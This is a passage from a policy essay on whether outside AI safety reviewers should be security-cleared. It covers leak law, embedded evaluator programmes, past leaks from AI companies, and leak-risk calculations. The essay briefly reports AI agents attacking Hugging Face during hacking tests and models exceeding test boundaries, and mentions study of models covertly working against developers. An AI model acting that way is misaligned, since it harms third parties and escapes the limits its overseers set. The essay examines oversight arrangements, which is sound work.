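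- **National defence information.** Section 793 can apply to a document that nobody has marked as classified. The Supreme Court has interpreted "national defense" broadly, so a private company's document about a weapon might qualify. Prosecutors must still show that disclosing it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.
- **Government records.** Prosecutors used section 641 against a Drug Enforcement Administration official who leaked unclassified documents. The law protects government property, which a company's own files normally are not.
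- **Nuclear data.** The Atomic Energy Act has its own penalties for disclosing restricted information about nuclear energy and weapons.

Other laws punish the theft of trade secrets, but they apply whether or not the thief holds a clearance.

In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (2026) proposed an optional nondisclosure form for federal employees, covering unclassified information that is confidential or proprietary and that they obtain through their official duties. The office says the form would only have employees acknowledge existing restrictions, not create new ones. Most civil servants now sign no nondisclosure agreement, according to NPR's *To stop leaks, the Trump administration wants federal workers to sign NDAs* (2026), though other rules limit what they may disclose.

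A clearance does give its holder another reason to protect a company's secrets. The adjudicative guideline on handling protected information includes proprietary information, so Marsh could lose her clearance for leaking her employer's business plan. Losing it would worry her if her next job required a clearance, but would matter little to a university researcher who had obtained one only to read a single company's files. An AI developer that showed either of them an unclassified safety report would have to rely mainly on its own contract and on the laws that apply to everyone.

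## What clearing outside AI reviewers would change

An outside reviewer sees an AI developer's confidential safety material to check the developer's claims, but does not work for the developer. Most of that material is trade secrets rather than classified information, so a reviewer who leaked it would rarely face the penalties that someone like Ellen Marsh could face. The developer could still require reviewers to pass a background investigation first.

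A company would find it hard to get a government clearance for an outside reviewer. Officials grant clearances only to people whose work requires classified information, so a researcher who will read only the company's own files doesn't qualify. Clearances also generally go only to US citizens. The company could instead pay a private firm to look into the reviewer's debts, arrests and past jobs, but the firm couldn't consult intelligence files on the reviewer's foreign contacts.

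### Who sees the material now

Some reviewers are civil servants. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Both governments vet their staff, more thoroughly for some posts than others. The minimum in Britain is a check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions, which is much less than a security clearance requires.

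Other reviewers belong to private organisations that developers invite to test their models, often shortly before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, suggests fitting the timing and depth of this testing to factors such as the risk and the assessor's qualifications. Contracts protect the developer's secrets, and one cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

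Developers already accept simple background checks for other kinds of work. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* requires subcontractors to verify their workers' identities and screen them for criminal records, as far as the law allows, before assigning them. OpenAI also checks the backgrounds of its own employees who can see customer data. These rules were not written for safety reviewers, and they require far less than the 136-page form that Marsh filled out.

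In September 2026 two developers promised outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic then chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

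At the end of that month, executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and, according to Reuters, has no rules on how to conduct the reviews. The companies can therefore decide how to vet the reviewers.

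OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessments on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares their terms:

| Organisation | What it will study | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
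| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI also vets the people who review it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports similar approval rights in many of the other assessments.

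OpenAI seems to rely more on restricting what reviewers can see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts, and "cool off periods". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm answer.

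### Six days at OpenAI

An earlier review shows the benefits and drawbacks of such limits. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. It let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigate, and they describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit.

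The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free credit to run OpenAI's models. They talked to nine of the company's researchers in some depth.

OpenAI controlled what the outside reviewers could access. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves, so they had to request data. They also couldn't run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had barred its own researchers from using too. The agreement limited them to seven questions, none of which asked whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public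 version.

On their first two visits, the reviewers worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, and they learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a joint project, was usually the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If the review had ended after two days as planned, they would have based their account on about a fifth of the transcripts.

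Wijk and colleagues also admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings. A background investigation would not reveal this kind of pressure, because it comes from depending on the developer for access, not from a reviewer's past.

### What has leaked from AI companies

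Employees, hackers and outside users have all been involved in losses from AI companies. Some of the best-known cases are:

| Company and date | Who was responsible | What got out |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, an engineer | More than 1,000 files, including material on AI chips and software |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An outside hacker | Details of its technology from an internal staff forum |
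| Meta, 2023 | Never publicly identified | The LLaMA language model |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Artists invited to test its video generator, Sora | Public use of the unreleased tool for about three hours |
| xAI, 2025 | A former engineer, according to xAI's lawsuit | Confidential files on its chatbot, allegedly before a move to OpenAI |

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Google had hired him in 2019, and he began copying files about three years later, around the time he became involved with technology companies in China. Like most of the spies in the government studies, he seems to have turned to espionage after he was hired, so a background investigation at hiring could hardly have predicted it. He avoided detection partly by copying text into a note-taking program and converting it to PDF files, which better monitoring might have caught. Vetting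 staff or reviewers would not have stopped the hacker who got into OpenAI's forum.

The two cases closest to a disclosure by an outside reviewer are LLaMA and Sora. Meta gave LLaMA to academics and other researchers after approving their applications individually, and within about a week someone had posted it on the forum 4chan. That person may have been an approved researcher or someone who got a copy from one. Without knowing who it was, nobody can say whether a background investigation would have raised any concern.

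OpenAI had invited the artists who released Sora to test and criticise the tool, and they openly protested that the company was using them as unpaid publicity. Checking their debts and arrests would probably not have predicted the protest. Neither they nor whoever posted LLaMA released a confidential safety report, so these cases are only a rough guide to the risk from reviewers.

Employees who talk to reviewers can also come under suspicion. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Giving the evaluators security clearances would not have settled the dispute, which was about what employees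 may share with them.

A few years without a leak from a reviewer would prove very little. If thirty reviewers each had a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, there would be a 74 percent chance that none did. Even at 5 percent each, about one year in five would pass without a leak. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 percent a year, a developer would need about 300 reviewer-years with no leaks. Apollo's team of six, working at OpenAI for four months, will add two reviewer-years. Some leaks might also go undetected, such as a reviewer quietly telling a rival something useful.

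### Four risks and what an investigator could find

Background investigations fit some of the risks from reviewers much better than others:

| Risk | What an investigator would examine | What could easily be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Theft for a foreign state | Foreign relatives, contacts, travel and property | A hidden agent, or someone recruited later |
| Sale to a rival developer | Debts and past dishonesty | A job offer the following year |
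| Disclosure on principle | Earlier breaches of rules | A decision made after reading the material |
| Carelessness | Alcohol problems and earlier security violations | Bad habits that never caused an incident |

Theft for a foreign state is the best match. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025) warns that foreign governments target American organisations working on AI, including their employees, contractors and academics. INSA is a trade association for intelligence and security organisations, and its members may benefit from stricter security rules. The paper cites a review of 865 cases of Chinese espionage and illegal exports, more than 60 of which (at least 7 percent) involved Chinese universities or professors. Those figures don't show what share of researchers with ties to those universities steal anything. AI research is highly international, so many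 harmless reviewers would have foreign relatives or former colleagues for an investigator to ask about.

Developers seem particularly worried about rivals. Reuters reports that they fear embedded evaluators will carry proprietary information to competitors, and that they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once. These measures address that risk more directly than a credit check does. An investigator can find out where a reviewer used to work, but not who will offer her a job next year, and she could take a useful training method to that job from memory, without copying a file.

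The organisations that employ reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. These ties are more likely to produce a lenient review than a leak. An adjudicator who read only the reviewers' personal files would miss these ties.

Disclosure on principle is a particular concern because many people become reviewers out of worry about the harm AI could do. If one of them found something alarming and the developer cut it from the report, that reviewer could come to believe, as Snowden and Winner did, that the public is entitled to know. An adjudicator who denied clearance to everyone with strong opinions about AI safety would exclude many of the people most willing to do the work.

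A lawful way to report concerns would probably do more to prevent such leaks. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can say publicly if redactions significantly affected its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These arrangements give a worried reviewer an alternative to sending documents to a newspaper, but they will help only if the reviewer trusts the committee to act.

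Careless reviewers can cause harm without disclosing anything. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries, partly because of how the tests had been set up. The credit check in a background investigation doesn't show whether someone can set up such a test safely.

Reviewers could also leak confidential material through the software they use. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents that wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents used OpenAI's own model. If a reviewer ran a competitor's model on the same files, confidential text could reach the competitor without the reviewer intending it. A developer can prevent this by supplying the computers and approving the tools, regardless of what it knows about the reviewer's character.

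### A calculation for thirty reviewers

Imagine that a developer shows its confidential safety material to thirty reviewers and that each has a 1 percent chance of leaking in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is each reviewer's yearly risk and *n* is the number of reviewers. The table compares clearing them with showing the material to fewer people:

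| Precaution | Reviewers | Yearly risk for each | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1% | 26% |
| Clear everyone | 30 | 0.68% | 19% |
| Halve the number | 15 | 1% | 14% |
| Do both | 15 | 0.68% | 10% |

The 1 percent figure is invented and high, at 800 times the yearly risk assumed earlier for cleared government workers. But at other levels of risk too, halving the number of reviewers lowers the chance of a leak more than clearing them does. If each reviewer had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would be 3 percent with no precautions, 2 percent with clearances and 1.5 percent with half as many reviewers. At 5 percent each, the chances would be 79, 65 and 54 percent.

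The clearance row assumes that vetting cuts each person's risk by 32 percent. That is the reduction calculated earlier, from Thompson's comparison of caught spies with their colleagues, for refusing everyone with an arrest record. It may not apply to AI reviewers at all, because they are a different population and might leak for different reasons.

Rejecting applicants through a real clearance process would probably reduce the risk of a leak by less. At the Defense Department's low refusal rate, and with the more generous of the two earlier guesses about how well adjudicators identify future offenders, the chance of a leak would fall only from 26.0 percent to 25.7 percent. Clearances might also discourage some risky people from applying, but nobody has measured this effect.

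The table doesn't account for the serious flaws that a smaller group of reviewers might miss. If each reviewer independently had a 10 percent chance of noticing a flaw, thirty reviewers would have a 96 percent chance of finding it, and fifteen would have a 79 percent chance. The difference might be smaller in practice, since reviewers in a team share their ideas and may all overlook the same thing. But a developer that prevented reviewer leaks by admitting nobody would have no outside check on its claims.

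A middle course is to keep all thirty reviewers but show each one only half the material. The chance of a leak would stay the same, but each leak could reveal only half as much. However, a reviewer might miss a problem that can be seen only by comparing two documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for wide access partly because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

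The formula also assumes that reviewers decide independently. If all thirty read the same alarming finding and the developer suppressed it, several might decide to leak at once. Clearing them would probably do little to prevent this, because the cause would be the finding, not a weakness in their backgrounds.

### Arguments for clearing reviewers

The best reason to clear some reviewers is that they need classified information. A reviewer may have to know classified facts to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Cleared reviewers could also receive classified briefings on how foreign intelligence services are trying to steal from AI developers. The law requires a clearance for this work, whether or not clearances prevent leaks, but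 not for checking whether a company followed its own safety policy.

INSA argues more broadly that the government should write rules for uncleared organisations like those for defence contractors, and policies like those for cleared individuals. If foreign governments target uncleared AI researchers as aggressively as INSA believes, the people who review AI developers are an obvious target too, because an embedded team may read material that a foreign service would otherwise have to obtain by hacking. A government investigation can check foreign ties against records that no private firm can see.

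Developers have asked for something similar in more general terms. Anthropic (2023) told a US government agency that outside auditors should be security-conscious and able to protect valuable intellectual property, whose theft could threaten national security. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that developers should guard against internal and external threats, and that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators. Neither position requires a clearance, but a clearance is an existing standard that security officers understand.

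Clearing reviewers to a familiar standard might persuade developers to share more with them. If OpenAI let cleared reviewers read internal messages and talk freely to employees, the public could learn much more about its safety practices. Clearances could then be worth having even if they did little to reduce leaks, provided the developer understood it was accepting more risk in exchange for better scrutiny.

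Government vetting could also make reviewers more independent of the developer. OpenAI can currently refuse a reviewer on security grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was really refusing someone who asks awkward questions. Government officials would have less reason to protect the company, but they would have the same power to exclude critics, including critics of the government's own AI policy.

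### Arguments against

The main objection is the lack of evidence. The ODNI reviewers acknowledged this for the criteria, and the National Research Council acknowledged it for the polygraph. Neither group was considering AI reviewers, but a developer that adopted the government's methods would have to rely on the same weak evidence.

Clearance delays would be a serious problem after an incident. If Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had needed to apply for clearances on 29 July, current waiting times for contractors suggest they would have waited until January 2027 for Secret or March for Top Secret. They published their report on 26 August. A pool of already cleared reviewers would solve this for planned reviews, but the public would then depend on whoever was in the pool. Interim clearances would help some others.

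That pool could be small. CNBC describes the evaluators as mostly a handful of nonprofits, and a citizenship requirement would exclude many researchers because the field recruits worldwide. INSA acknowledges that background checks may be too expensive for smaller organisations. Large consulting firms could more easily afford the checks, but they are also more likely to do other business with the developers. In a public letter described by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded reviewers should have no other significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

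A clearance could also be used to pressure reviewers. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If a reviewer's next job depended on keeping a clearance, she would have another reason not to offend whoever could revoke it. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for reviewers to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

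Another objection is that a clearance could displace more useful controls. The National Research Council had the same worry about the polygraph. A security officer at an AI company might stop checking what a reviewer reads once she has a Top Secret clearance, much as Jack Teixeira's colleagues trusted one another. Nobody has shown that clearances generally make people careless, but a company that dropped its access limits and logs would have no other safeguard if the adjudicator misjudged someone.

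### Unearned assurance

Clearing reviewers gives a developer unearned assurance if it makes the developer feel safer than the measured reduction in risk warrants. For example, executives might believe that clearances have cut the chance of a leak from 26 percent to 5 percent. Even if vetting achieved the full 32 percent reduction, the true chance would be about 19 percent, and 14 percentage points of their confidence would be unearned. Nobody has measured any reduction for AI reviewers, so for now all the assurance that a clearance gives against leaks is unearned, though the real reduction may be greater than zero.

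False confidence does the most harm when it changes what people do. If each cleared reviewer is 32 percent less likely to leak, the developer can admit 44 of them at the same overall risk as 30 uncleared ones, which would be a real gain in scrutiny. But if the developer feels safe enough to admit 60, the chance of a leak rises to 34 percent, higher than before it cleared anyone. Showing each reviewer more material has a similar effect. If a cleared reviewer can read about 47 percent more than an uncleared one, the expected amount of leaked material is the same as before clearing.

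Developers could not easily get the assurance by counting leaks. If clearances cut the share of reviewers who leak in a year from 1 percent to 0.68 percent, researchers would have to follow nearly 13,000 cleared reviewers and as many uncleared ones for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Minor breaches, such as putting a file into an unapproved program, are probably more common and so easier to study. If 20 percent of uncleared reviewers committed a minor breach in a year and clearances cut that share by the same proportion, about 530 people in each group would be enough. No single developer has that many reviewers, so several would have to pool their records, and the results would apply mainly to carelessness.
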